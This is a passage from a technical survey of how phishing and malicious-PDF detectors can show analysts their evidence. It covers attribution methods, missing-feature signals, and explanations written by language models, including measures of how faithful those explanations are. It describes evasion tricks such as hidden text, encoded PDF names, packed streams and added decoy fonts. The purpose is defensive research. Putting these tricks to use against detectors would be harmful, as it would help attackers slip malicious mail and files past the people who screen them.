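Passages in the body are harder to trace, because many detectors clean the text before they classify it. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a typical routine. It strips the HTML tags, converts coded characters to normal ones, removes footers and quoted replies, changes everything to lower case and shortens runs of spaces. After that, the tenth character of the cleaned text is no longer the tenth character of the email. The tool needs an offset map, which is a table that links each cleaned character to its original position:

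```
source     Please <b>PAY</b>  today
cleaned    please pay today

"pay"      cleaned 7–9      →  source 10–12
"today"    cleaned 11–15    →  source 19–23
```

The positions count from zero. Without the map, a tool would have to search the source for the highlighted word. That search fails if the sender has put hidden characters between the letters, and if a word such as "your" occurs twice, it can't identify which one the model scored.

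Park and colleagues note that phishing emails routinely include hidden text to evade detection. If hidden words cause the verdict, a tool that highlights only the visible message will miss them, so it should also show the hidden passage and label it as hidden.

### Which features have a location

Features differ in how precisely a tool can trace them:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the tool can show |
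|---|---|---|
| Single item | An action that runs on opening | The object and its chain of references |
| Count | Seven links | All seven links |
| Relation | From and Reply-To domains differ | Both header lines, side by side |
| Aggregate | Average stream length | No single source |

A count can be traced to a set of locations, but its attribution can't be used to tell which of them matters. Suppose an email has seven links and the link count gets +0.14. Deleting any one link leaves a count of six, so deleting them in turn won't identify the worst one, and neither will assigning +0.02 to each. The tool should highlight every link and leave it to the analyst, or to a separate check of each address, to find the dangerous one.

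Aggregate features are the hardest to trace. The PDFRate detector has 202 features, according to Liu and colleagues, and some of them describe where keywords occur in the file. An average position depends on every occurrence, just as an average stream length depends on every stream. If a PDF has streams of 100, 120, 140 and 9,640 bytes, the average is 2,500. A tool could point to the longest stream as the main contributor, but four unremarkable streams of 2,500 bytes would give the classifier the same number. A more accurate display would show the average itself next to the usual range for benign files.

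Shrinking the input also makes locations less precise. Some malware classifiers turn a program's bytes into the pixels of a grey image and resize it. In a bachelor's thesis, *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) traced the highlighted rows of such images back to named sections of the program, using each section's starting position and size. If a program of a million bytes becomes an image with 224 rows, each row covers about 4,500 bytes, so the method can identify a section of the program but not an individual instruction.

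A feature that records an absence has no position at all, and showing it takes a different approach.

### Evidence that has to be decoded

Because object 6 is compressed, the tool has to decompress it and store a second address that points to a place in the decoded text, such as "object 6, decoded, line 12". It should keep both addresses because the analyst reads the decoded text but may need the original bytes for a report or to search for the same content in other files.

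One round of decoding may not be enough, because a PDF can apply several encodings to the same stream and can pack whole objects into a compressed stream. If object 5 were packed this way, a program that searched the raw file for /JavaScript would find nothing. The script may also generate more code when it runs. A tool can capture that code by running the file on an isolated machine. Because the generated code has no position in the file, the tool can only point to the script that generated it.

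Attackers also disguise the names of entries. PDF allows characters in a name to be written as numeric codes, so /#55RI means the same as /URI. Liu and colleagues note that this defeats classifiers that count keywords or record structural paths. An extractor can count the names correctly if it decodes them first. The display should show both forms, because the disguise is itself suspicious.

Many malicious PDFs are malformed, sometimes because the attacker is exploiting a fault in the viewer. Liu and colleagues ran six existing PDF parsers on about 65,000 files. Every parser stopped early on some files, from 238 for the most tolerant parser to 5,971 for the least. Their own parser never stopped early. It scans the file from start to end and repairs what it finds, for instance by adding a missing bracket or creating an empty object when a reference points to one that doesn't exist. A tool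 that displays evidence from a repaired file should mark the repairs, or an analyst may search the original file for an object that the parser added.

Once the tool has decoded the content, it must display it safely. It should show scripts and HTML as plain text, disable links, and load no remote images, because an image request can reveal to the sender that someone has opened the message. To show how a document looks, the tool can open it on an isolated machine and send the analyst a screenshot. Check Point's *Preview Malicious PDFs with Visual and Forensic Clarity* announces a commercial feature of this kind, which puts a screenshot of the PDF beside a report of the indicators that led to the detection. Check Point claims that analysts will validate detections faster, but gives no measurements.

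The display also has to be in the program analysts already use. The explanation tool that Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied was separate from the main dashboard, so analysts had to switch programs to use it.

### Classifiers built on parts of the file

Some recent classifiers take objects or passages as input instead of a row of measurements, which should make the evidence easier to locate. They differ in how much of that evidence they show the analyst.

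The PDF classifier of Liu and colleagues rewrites every object as short lines of text. Each line has the object's number and version, the name of the entry, the type of value and the value. Three of the lines for the blank-page PDF would be:

```
1-0,  /OpenAction,  ref,   5-0
5-0,  /S,           name,  /JavaScript
5-0,  /JS,          ref,   6-0
```

A language model turns the lines for each object into a list of numbers. A graph neural network then combines these lists along the references between objects and produces two probabilities, malicious and benign. Since every line starts with an object number, a developer could trace an object's score back to the file. But the classifier outputs only the verdict, and Liu and colleagues did not build a display of evidence for analysts.

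Researchers who study malicious programs have developed ways to explain graph classifiers, and these might work for PDFs. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes several that pick out the most influential part of a program's control-flow graph, which maps the order in which blocks of code can run. However, the highest-scoring connections may be scattered across the graph. In a PDF, a tool might highlight the link from object 5 to object 6 but not the link from the catalog that triggers it. The tool could fill the gap by adding the path from the trailer, as long as it marks which links the model scored and which the tool added for context.

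A score for a block of code may also mean little to an investigator. *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (2025) addresses this with a library of graph fragments from known malicious and benign programs. A fragment enters the library only if the classifier labels it correctly without the rest of the program. The tool then compares new files with these fragments. For a PDF, the analyst might see that the chain from /OpenAction to a script resembles one from a known attack.

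Even a good graph explainer could not trace this PDF classifier's verdict to a suspicious line of script. Before the text reaches the language model, Liu and colleagues reduce each line to the entry's name and the type of its value, so "/JS, ref, 6-0" becomes "JS_ref". They store the contents of streams separately. The model therefore never processes the code in object 6, and its verdict depends on how the file is put together. A tool that displayed the script as evidence would have to make clear that the classifier had not used it.

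*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies emails by the relations between typed entities, which are pieces of a message with a known role, such as the sender's domain, the real target of a link or an urgent phrase. It looks for 40 types of entity and compares the text of each pair with five measures: whether they are identical, whether one contains the other, how long a run of characters they share, how many words they share, and how similar they are in length. It keeps the highest score for each pair. A search procedure then selects the pairs most useful for detection, and a linear classifier adds up their scores.

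The system reached an F1 of 0.9675 on 29,142 emails. Shang and colleagues then padded the phishing emails until harmless text made up 80% of each body. F1 fell only to 0.9579 because the padding didn't change the headers or links.

PhishSigma++ gives analysts a summary with lines such as "brand-sender mismatch" and "urgency-link pressure". Shang and colleagues say the summary covers entity types and general themes, not the specific values that conflict. An analyst who reads "brand-sender mismatch" still has to find the brand and the sender in the message.

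Keeping only the highest score removes more of the evidence. The two domains in the supplier email, parcel-notes.example and quickpost.example, share only their ending. But they are 20 and 17 characters long, so the length measure gives 17/20 = 0.85, the highest of the five scores. The system would keep 0.85 with no record that it came from length alone. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this loss. When they kept all five scores, F1 was only slightly lower, at 0.9639.

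The paper's worked example shows why analysts need the values. In the sample email, the sender's address and the link's real target share the domain account-review-mail.malicious. By the published formula, the pair should score 1 for an exact match, but the example gives about 0.18 and the summary reports "sender-URL divergence". Anonymising the email may have introduced the mistake. An analyst who could see both domains would notice at once that they match, but could not tell from the theme alone.

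Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, describe a detector that does show located evidence. It checks whether an email comes from the organisation it claims to come from:

1. It renders the email as a page and reads the text from the image, so invisible characters have no effect.
2. A language model marks the phrases that claim an identity and the phrases that ask the recipient to do something.
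3. Another model matches the claimed identity to a list of organisations and their official email domains.
4. The detector raises an alert if the sender's domain is not on the list for that organisation and the email also asks for an action.

PiMRef's explanation names the claimed organisation and the address that conflicts with it, and a version for Outlook shows the alert inside the mail program. In the supplier email, PiMRef could mark "Norbury Fasteners" and "Reply to this message for bank details", then report that parcel-notes.example is not Norbury's domain. This would work only if Norbury were on PiMRef's list, which initially covers 3,650 organisations. A small supplier would probably be missing unless the company added it. Because PiMRef reads an image, its highlights mark positions on the rendered page, and a tool would need another matching step to find the same words in the HTML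 source.

PiMRef's false alarms show that accurate evidence can still support a wrong verdict. It flagged 250 of 90,155 benign emails from public collections. Most had a real mismatch with an innocent cause, such as a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter sent from its parent company's domain, dowjones.com. The supplier email would be a similar false alarm if Norbury had hired a billing firm. Ten senders caused 216 of the 250 alarms, so a short list of approved senders would prevent most of them.

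Those collections mostly date from 2008 or earlier, and companies may well use outside mailing services more often now. A small trial on newer mail was encouraging. Among 9,369 messages in three volunteers' mailboxes, 90.29% of PiMRef's alerts were correct, which implies about ten false alarms. But the researchers had sent nearly all the phishing emails in that trial as simulations.

Dropping the requirement that the email ask for an action raised the false-positive rate on another benign collection from 1.19% to 13.79%. A display that showed only the mismatched domain would therefore leave out half the reason for the alert.

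To test whether a tool highlights the right passage, researchers need emails in which people have already marked it, but many datasets label only the whole message. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) provides 146 synthetic emails with yes-or-no flags for six cues, including urgent language and external senders. *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails* (2025) uses expert yes-or-no labels for 40 techniques in each email. A flag for urgent language doesn't identify the urgent sentence. For PiMRef's training data, one person marked the exact phrases in 2,086 emails and another reviewed the labels. The two agreed 83% of the time, so even passages marked by hand are an imperfect standard for judging a tool's highlights.

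## Showing that something expected is missing

The blank-page PDF contains a script but no fonts. A document meant for reading nearly always contains fonts, while a file built only to run a script doesn't need them, so a classifier can learn to treat missing fonts as a sign of malice. A tool can display the script, but the missing fonts are harder to show because they have no position in the file to highlight.

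Warnecke and colleagues counted how often certain features occur in 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious PDFs:

| Feature | Benign files with it | Malicious files with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| Mismatch in producer data | 97.5% | 16.6% |
| JavaScript | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Actions | 16.4% | 73.8% |

The figures date from 2019, and the files are from 2018 or earlier, since Guo and colleagues used the same collection that year. Alani and Damiani's newer collection, whose malicious files date from 2017 to 2025, shows a similar pattern. Lack of text ranked high in their SHAP analysis, and a low page count also pushed the verdict towards malicious. However, text and fonts are different measurements, and a SHAP ranking doesn't give frequencies, so these results can't show whether the font percentages still hold.

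### How much a missing element proves

A likelihood ratio can measure how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the share of malicious files with a property divided by the share of benign files with it.

```
no fonts      (100 − 20.8) / (100 − 98.4)  =  79.2 / 1.6  ≈  50
JavaScript    88.0 / 6.0                                  ≈  15
```

In this collection, missing fonts were stronger evidence of malice than the presence of a script. A missing feature can also suggest that a file is benign, since a lack of JavaScript was about eight times as common in benign files as in malicious ones.

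A ratio of 50 does not make a file without fonts 50 times more likely to be malicious than benign. That depends on how common malicious files are to begin with. The following table applies the same percentages to 100,000 PDFs:

| Share of all PDFs that are malicious | Malicious, no fonts | Benign, no fonts | Benign share of files without fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the collection | 39,600 | 800 | 2% |
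| 2% | 1,584 | 1,568 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 79 | 1,598 | 95% |

According to Alani and Damiani, the 2% is roughly what Nissim and colleagues found in 2019 among about two million PDFs on CiteSeerX, a search engine for scientific papers. The 0.1% is the assumed rate for the hypothetical company in the first section. At that rate, an analyst who opened every PDF without fonts would find about 20 harmless files for each malicious one.

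Combining signs helps, but their ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent within each class. If fonts and scripts were independent in this way, a file with a script and no fonts would have a ratio of about 730, and its chance of being malicious in the last row would rise from 5% to 42%. They probably aren't, so a developer should count how often the combination occurs. A lack of text and a lack of fonts overlap even more, so a display that lists them as separate signs may count the same blank page twice.

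The benign percentage is the weakest part of the calculation, because training files may not resemble a company's mail. Office scanners often produce PDFs with one image per page and no fonts. If 10% of a company's benign PDFs were like this, the ratio would fall from 50 to about 8. Alani and Damiani kept only benign files between 25 kB and 1.5 MB, so their collection may also not represent ordinary attachments.

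The "producer mismatch" row shows why such data calls for caution. Nearly all the benign files had this feature, so its absence has a ratio of about 33 in favour of malice. Judging by its name, the feature records conflicting information about the program that made the file, and most people would find its presence suspicious. The ratio may be a result of how the files were collected, and an analyst would have good reason to distrust it as evidence.

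### Why some methods give absence no score

LIME and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline can't attribute any part of a verdict to a lack of fonts. Both use zero to represent a hidden value, so they treat "no fonts" and "font count unknown" as the same thing.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends that integrated gradients use a baseline to which the model gives a score near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. For a PDF classifier, an all-zero row is hardly neutral, because it describes a file with no pages, text or fonts.

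The smooth model from the earlier section shows the effect. There the third feature was 1 when fonts were absent. Suppose the extractor instead records 1 when fonts are present, so that the blank-page PDF has a value of 0. Integrated gradients then gives these attributions:

| | All-zero baseline | Benign baseline: fonts, no script, no automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the baseline | 0.20 | 0.10 |
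| JavaScript present | +0.575 | +0.533 |
| Automatic action present | +0.175 | +0.183 |
| Fonts absent | 0 | +0.133 |
| Score of the blank-page PDF | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both columns add up correctly, but the all-zero baseline has no fonts, so the effect of their absence is already included in its starting score of 0.20, where it can't be seen separately. The benign baseline contains fonts, so the method can attribute part of the change in score to their absence.

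*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) states the general rule that the score does not reflect anything the file and the baseline have in common. A single benign file used as the baseline can therefore reveal a missing element only if it contains that element. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead averages over baselines drawn from a dataset. If the dataset were Warnecke and colleagues' benign PDFs, 98.4% of the comparisons could register the missing fonts. SHAP also requires choosing a baseline, and Alani and Damiani's chart shows that SHAP can credit a missing element.

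An all-zero baseline also prevents integrated gradients from listing a missing feature as evidence. In Warnecke and colleagues' study, fonts were among the five features the method ranked highest for benign verdicts. With that baseline, it can list the fonts in a benign file but not their absence from a malicious one, which is when an analyst most needs to know about them. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation for security. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), layer-wise relevance propagation implicitly uses a zero baseline too.

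Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found the same blind spot in image classifiers. They trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. When the network answered "no green pixel", integrated gradients highlighted only pixels of other colours. When they used the method to explain the "no green pixel" score for an image that did contain a green pixel, it gave that pixel a negative attribution.

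A PDF tool could do something similar by explaining the malicious score of a benign file that has fonts. If the fonts receive a negative attribution, they lower that score, and the tool can report that the suspicious file lacks them. This takes extra computation because the tool must explain other files as well as the one in the alert. Hesse and colleagues tested only images, and they caution that a negative attribution alone doesn't prove that a model relies on a feature's absence.

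### Naming what would change the verdict

An analyst who asks why a file is malicious usually wants to know why it is malicious rather than benign. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, reports that most authors in the area see all why-questions as comparisons like this. The answer can include something the file lacks.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method of contrastive explanation. The method looks for a small set of present features that is enough for the verdict, called pertinent positives, and a small set of features that must stay absent for the verdict to hold, called pertinent negatives. In the paper's medical example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu,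 so those two symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

To find pertinent negatives, the method searches for a small addition d that changes the verdict on the input x:

```
minimise   c × loss(x + d)  +  β × Σ |d(i)|  +  Σ d(i)²
           +  γ × unrealism(x + d)
```

The loss falls as another class overtakes the original one. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. The last term penalises unrealistic results by measuring how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal examples, rebuilds the altered one. For a PDF, such a penalty could make the search less likely to add text without the fonts needed to draw it. The constants c, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

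A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change of any kind, including a removal, that would alter the verdict, while a pertinent negative is a missing feature whose addition would alter it. The blank-page PDF scores 0.95. If the classifier calls files malicious above 0.85, fonts are a pertinent negative because adding them lowers the score to 0.80. If the threshold is 0.50, adding fonts is not enough, but removing the script lowers the score to 0.30. The counterfactual is then "this file would be benign without the JavaScript".

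*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so developers can use the same algorithms for both. Hesse and colleagues object that counterfactuals often don't reveal whether a model relies on the presence of one thing or the absence of another, because swapping part of an image removes one thing and adds another at the same time. This problem matters less for a list of PDF features, where "add fonts" and "remove JavaScript" are separate changes. But several changes can be equally small. At the 0.85 threshold, adding fonts, removing the script and removing the automatic action would each change the verdict, so a tool that shows only one of them gives an incomplete explanation.

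Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried their method on a large company's invoices, which a neural network had classified as low, medium or high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. One high-risk invoice had a large amount, a risky type of goods and only a post office box as an address. The method identified two missing elements: the vendor wasn't in the company's register and had no DUNS number, a business identifier. The experts agreed that having both would have lowered the risk somewhat. An accounts department might make similar checks on Norbury Fasteners. The experts found the missing elements plausible, but the trial didn't test whether seeing them improved anyone's decisions. A later section covers an experiment that compared counterfactual warnings with feature-based ones.

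Any file lacks far more things than it contains, so a complete list of what is missing would be useless. The blank-page PDF, for example, has no images, bookmarks, tables or embedded videos. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when the two classes are similar, and warn that dissimilar classes may produce too many to take in. A tool should list a missing element only if its absence affected the score and comparable benign files usually have it.

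### Displaying an absence

A useful statement of absence includes what the tool expected, how common it is, and where it would have been. For the blank-page PDF, using Warnecke and colleagues' figures and the attribution from the benign baseline, it might be:

```
missing          fonts
attribution      +0.133 towards malicious
how common       984 of 1,000 benign PDFs have fonts
                 208 of 1,000 malicious PDFs have fonts
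compared with    5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious PDFs, 2018 or earlier
would appear in  object 3 (the page), under /Resources, /Font
search           all 6 objects read, streams decompressed, no errors
```

The tool can't highlight missing fonts, but it can open object 3 to show the analyst a page with no /Resources entry. The line describing the comparison files lets the analyst judge whether the percentages apply to this file. For a scanned document, the tool should compare it with other scans, most of which may lack fonts too.

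The "search" line matters because an extractor can miss fonts in a packed object or a damaged file. Alani and Damiani's extractor records −1 for text when it can't read a corrupted file, and 0 when it finds fewer than 50 characters. A display should show the first as "could not check" and the second as "not found", because a failed check may be suspicious but doesn't show that the text is missing.

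For features with a range of values, a small chart can show how unusual the file is. Model maintainers interviewed by Nyre-Yu and colleagues suggested a sparkline, a miniature graph that marks where the file falls among all the values of a feature. A page count of 1 might fall in a crowded part of its graph, while a text length of 0 might fall at the far end of another.

The idea of showing analysts what is "present (or missing)" in an email or PDF also came from the same interviews with three maintainers, but the study did not test such a display.

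### Missing elements in email

Receiving mail servers commonly record SPF, DKIM and DMARC results in a header line called Authentication-Results. If a missing result affects a classifier's verdict, the display needs to show why the result is missing. The line may be absent because the server made no check, as can happen with internal mail, or it may report "none" for DKIM because the message has no signature. The display also needs to distinguish both cases from a failed check, in which the server tested the message and found a problem.

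The sender's past messages are often the best comparison. A missing DKIM signature means little if the sender has never used one, but "No DKIM signature, although the last 40 messages from this domain had one" gives the analyst something specific to investigate. The message could be an imitation, or the sender may have changed mail systems.

The supplier email passes authentication, but the company has never received mail from its address. A tool could search the mail records and report: "No earlier messages from parcel-notes.example in 24 months. Norbury Fasteners wrote 62 times in that period, always from another domain." The search period matters because a company that keeps only 90 days of mail could mistake a supplier who writes twice a year for a new sender.

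The type of message also affects how strongly a new address suggests fraud. Suppose 90% of fraudulent payment requests come from new addresses, compared with 5% of genuine ones. A new address then has a likelihood ratio of 18. For sales enquiries, if the fraudulent share is also 90% but the genuine share is 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. These percentages are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past mail.

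The supplier email also lacks the invoice it mentions. Here the tool can highlight the words "Invoice 4471" in the subject line, which lead the reader to expect an invoice, and note beside them that the message has no attachment or link. The analyst can then ask the real Norbury whether invoice 4471 exists.

### Harmless absences and added elements

An expected element is often missing because of unusual but harmless software. Like scanners, some design programs produce readable pages with no fonts, because they convert letters to shapes. An old office printer may send mail without a DKIM signature. Comparing each file with others from the same program would reduce these false alarms. However, an attacker can write any program name in a PDF's metadata, so the tool should rely on something harder to fake, such as a known internal device. Even then, a missing element is usually only a reason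 to look further.

Attackers can also add what is missing. They could add a font and a few lines of white text to the white page of the blank-page PDF, and the script would still run. Removing the script would also lower the score but would disable the attack.

Hesse and colleagues showed that a model can fail badly when it relies on absence. They trained a network on skin images in which every benign example contained a coloured patch. The network recognised 99% of malignant images without a patch, but none once the researchers added one. Training that discouraged the network from using the patch as a sign of a benign image raised recognition of malignant images with a patch to 17%. Also discouraging it from using a missing patch as a sign of malignancy raised this to 43%. The researchers built this bias into the data deliberately, so a PDF classifier with many other features may be less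 fragile.

Missing fonts can remain useful evidence even if some attackers start to add fonts. If half of the malicious files that now lack fonts gained them, the likelihood ratio for missing fonts would fall from 50 to 25, which is still strong evidence. But the presence of fonts would favour a benign verdict by only 1.6 to 1, down from almost 5 to 1. The presence of an element that anyone can add should therefore give an analyst little reassurance.

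A tool can make such additions less effective by checking whether the element does anything. A font that no page uses, or text that no reader can see, has a location in the file, so the tool can show it to the analyst as evidence. In email, some missing elements are much harder to supply. A fraudster can send a harmless message a week early so that the address is no longer new, but they would probably have to break into Norbury's systems to write from the domain it has used for years and pass that domain's authentication checks.

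## Explanations written by language models

Analysts have to combine attribution charts, highlighted header lines and notes about missing fonts into an explanation themselves. A language model can do this for them and write the explanation in ordinary sentences. In some systems, a separate classifier produces the verdict and the attributions, and the language model only puts them into words. In others, one language model reads the email, gives the verdict and writes the reasons.

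### Putting a classifier's output into words

The phishing classifier built by Sajad, which ranked "your" as its most influential word, has an explanation layer that works in four steps:

1. DistilBERT gives the email a label and a confidence.
2. LIME scores the words, and the program keeps the ten with the largest scores in either direction.
3. The program puts the label, the confidence and the ten words into a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a short justification that relates the words to common phishing tactics, such as urgency or impersonation, and uses no other evidence.
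4. Flan-T5-Small, a small language model, writes one or two sentences.

Flan-T5 receives only ten words from the email, without their context, which limits what it can make up but also gives it little information. For the genuine security alert that the classifier wrongly flagged, the explanation mentions "urgency tactics", yet none of the ten words expresses urgency. They are "your", "update", "security", "secure", "official", "app", "activity", "account", "by" and "if". The mention of urgency happens to fit the email, which says "immediately", but that word was not in the prompt. Flan-T5 probably took the idea from the prompt's list of tactics.

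The explanations of benign verdicts are even less useful. The language model wrote the same sentence for two correctly classified legitimate emails and one phishing email that the classifier missed, saying that the message contains "no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens". For the missed email, this contradicts the evidence in the prompt, where LIME had counted "your" and "subscription" towards phishing. Only the confidence differed, at 0.71 for the missed email and 0.96 and 0.99 for the other two.

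Sajad asked 30 volunteers to enter any email they liked and rate the explanation. They gave it 4.34 out of 5 for helping them understand the result and 4.22 for being concise. The pilot had no comparison group and did not test whether the explanations matched the classifier or helped anyone spot a wrong verdict.

*EXPLICATE* (2025) describes a larger system of the same kind. Its classifier, a logistic regression that adds up weighted features, was trained on a collection of about 193,000 emails. LIME and SHAP score the features, and the system's Feature Mapper replaces names such as "feature_26" with readable ones such as "urgency_keywords". DeepSeek v3, a large language model, then receives the scores and the whole email and writes an explanation in one of four styles, from simple to technical.

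On 50 test emails, the explanations scored 94.2% for correctness relative to the classifier's output, 87.6% for covering the main indicators and 96.8% for agreeing with the verdict. The paper doesn't say who gave these scores. They are probably averages of graded marks, since 96.8% of 50 is not a whole number. The paper reports no trial in which analysts used the explanations to make a decision.

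The paper's samples show two kinds of error that such scores can hide. One test email reads "Urgent: Your account will be suspended. Click here to verify." A sample explanation, apparently of this email, quotes the words "account suspended". The meaning is close enough, but an analyst who searched the email for that phrase would not find it. Worse, the sample in the technical style gives the urgent wording a CVSS score of 7.4 and the link 8.2. CVSS rates the severity of software vulnerabilities and does not apply to the wording of an email. No step in the pipeline calculates CVSS scores, so DeepSeek seems to have invented the numbers.

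Because DeepSeek receives the whole email, it can also cite evidence that the classifier never used, and readers may not notice. An, Ng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explain why messages were probably scams (*Grounded but Misleading*, 2026). Only some prompts included the ten words that had most influenced a separate classifier. When 28 people rated how well the explanations referred to specific cues in the message, the averages were 3.89 out of 5 with the classifier's words and 3.96 without them. A reader's impression that an explanation is well grounded is therefore weak evidence that it reflects the classifier.

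*Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System* (Ali, 2026), a master's thesis, applies the same arrangement to Windows programs and adds a knowledge base that describes what each feature means. The language model receives the top LIME and SHAP features with the relevant knowledge base entries, then writes separate explanations for analysts, managers and ordinary users. The models are small enough to run on the organisation's own computers, so no data has to be sent outside it.

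A knowledge base like this would help with PDFs. For the blank-page PDF, the model could look up "contains_text = 0" and write "the file has fewer than 50 characters of text" without guessing what the name means. It still couldn't describe what the script does unless the prompt included the decompressed code.

### Explaining another tool's verdict

A language model can also explain a verdict without any information about how the detector reached it. PhishXplain, described by Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, does this for websites. It starts when a tool such as Google Safe Browsing blocks a page, and it builds a more detailed warning:

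1. It captures the page's address and its HTML as the browser displays it.
2. It puts numbered markers around the parts that users see, such as paragraphs, links, buttons and forms.
3. A first prompt asks Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, to match the numbered parts to a table of 26 common phishing features. It can choose up to four.
4. For each feature, a second prompt asks the model to find the exact suspicious text and insert it into a prewritten sentence. The sentence about spelling errors, for instance, has gaps for the misspelled words.
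5. The program draws a box around each suspicious part in a screenshot and shows the sentences beside it.

The fixed table and sentences limit what the model can write. On 100 live phishing sites, two experts found that 87% of the features it listed were present. Among those, 93% of the inserted details were accurate, so roughly four in five listed features were both present and correctly described. The program located the right piece of HTML for 88% of the features. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the three percentages rose to 90%, 95% and 94%, but each page took about a minute instead of two seconds.

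These figures measure whether the warning describes the page correctly. PhishXplain has no access to the reason the page was blocked. According to Saha Roy and colleagues, tools like Google Safe Browsing rely mainly on lists of known bad addresses, so the page may have been blocked because its address was on a list. The warning can still be useful to readers, and a later section covers experiments with warnings of this type. But the expert check used only confirmed phishing sites. If the blocking tool had flagged a harmless login page by mistake, PhishXplain would still ask the model for suspicious features in its first prompt, and the model could cite the page's form, button and password request.

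### One model for the verdict and the reasons

In the last experiment of *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), a single language model gives a verdict, a category of phishing technique and a justification. The study tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describes the correctly formatted justifications as high-quality and logically sound. This assesses how well the justifications support the verdicts, but even a sound justification may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

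Automatic measures of writing quality have the same weakness. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025), which describes a system of several cooperating language models, reports that its explanations have a perplexity of 25, a topic coherence of 0.35 and a reading-ease score of 41. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is to another language model, and a low value indicates fluent text. An explanation could get the same three scores while giving the wrong reason for the verdict.

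The reason a language model gives for a verdict can differ from what caused the verdict. For example, a model might label the supplier email "malicious" and then write "because the sender demands payment today". The model computed the verdict from every word in the prompt, through billions of numerical operations. It then generated the explanation one word at a time, with the email and its own verdict as input. Training rewards explanations that sound sensible, and nothing in the process requires them to report the earlier computation. The verdict might have depended mostly on the unfamiliar domain ending ".example". Asking for the reasons first lets them influence the verdict, but the verdict can still depend on something the model never mentions.

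When a separate classifier gives the verdict, a developer can at least compare the language model's explanation with the classifier's stored attributions, as the Flan-T5 examples show. If one language model produces both the verdict and the explanation, the developer would have to compute attributions for that model, and a hosted service may return only text.

Researchers usually call the fidelity of a language model's explanation its faithfulness. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, tested one aspect of it with a measure called CC-SHAP. They estimated Shapley values for the words of an email twice, first for their effect on the verdict and then for their effect on the explanation. The measure compares the two lists:

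```
c(j)     =  φ(j) / Σ |φ(i)|          share of word j
CC-SHAP  =  cosine similarity of the shares for the verdict
            and the shares for the explanation
```

A CC-SHAP value of 1 means that the same words mattered in the same proportions for the verdict and the explanation. Suppose "today", "balance" and "bank" have shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for the verdict, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.58, because the verdict depended mostly on "today" and the explanation mostly on "bank".

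Kuikel and colleagues applied the measure to three models on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails:

| Model | Phishing emails recognised | CC-SHAP on phishing | Legitimate emails recognised | CC-SHAP on legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Wizard 7B | 80% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.19 |

The model that recognised the most phishing emails had by far the lowest consistency. The two Llama models called most of the phishing emails legitimate, and their explanations depended on the same words as those wrong verdicts. An analyst therefore could not have used consistency to tell whether a verdict was correct.

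With 20 emails of each kind, the difference between 80% and 40% is eight emails. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones. CC-SHAP compares only which words affected the verdict and the explanation, so an explanation could depend on the same words as the verdict and still make a false statement about them.

### Microsoft's triage agent

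Security vendors sell language-model tools for email triage as agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent gives a verdict and a written explanation for each email that employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's own trial of the agent before its general release.

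Bono prints two of the agent's explanations. In one, the agent classifies an email as malicious because it contains a fake notification from DocuSign, a document-signing service, with a link to a domain that isn't legitimate. The explanation does not name the domain or quote the message. In the other, the agent classifies an email as harmless because its sender domain, branding and unsubscribe options fit a professional newsletter. This explanation mentions that the sender is new and the domain's reputation is unknown, but names neither the sender nor the domain. Both explanations are easy to follow, but the analyst has to open the email to look for the evidence.

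The trial used 93 real emails reported by Microsoft employees, 11 of them malicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked through a randomly ordered queue without the agent. A second group of 56 had a queue that listed the emails the agent judged malicious first, and could also see the agent's verdicts and explanations. The other 59 had the same order but saw nothing from the agent.

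The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono introduced some. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue included one wrong benign verdict and one wrong malicious verdict.

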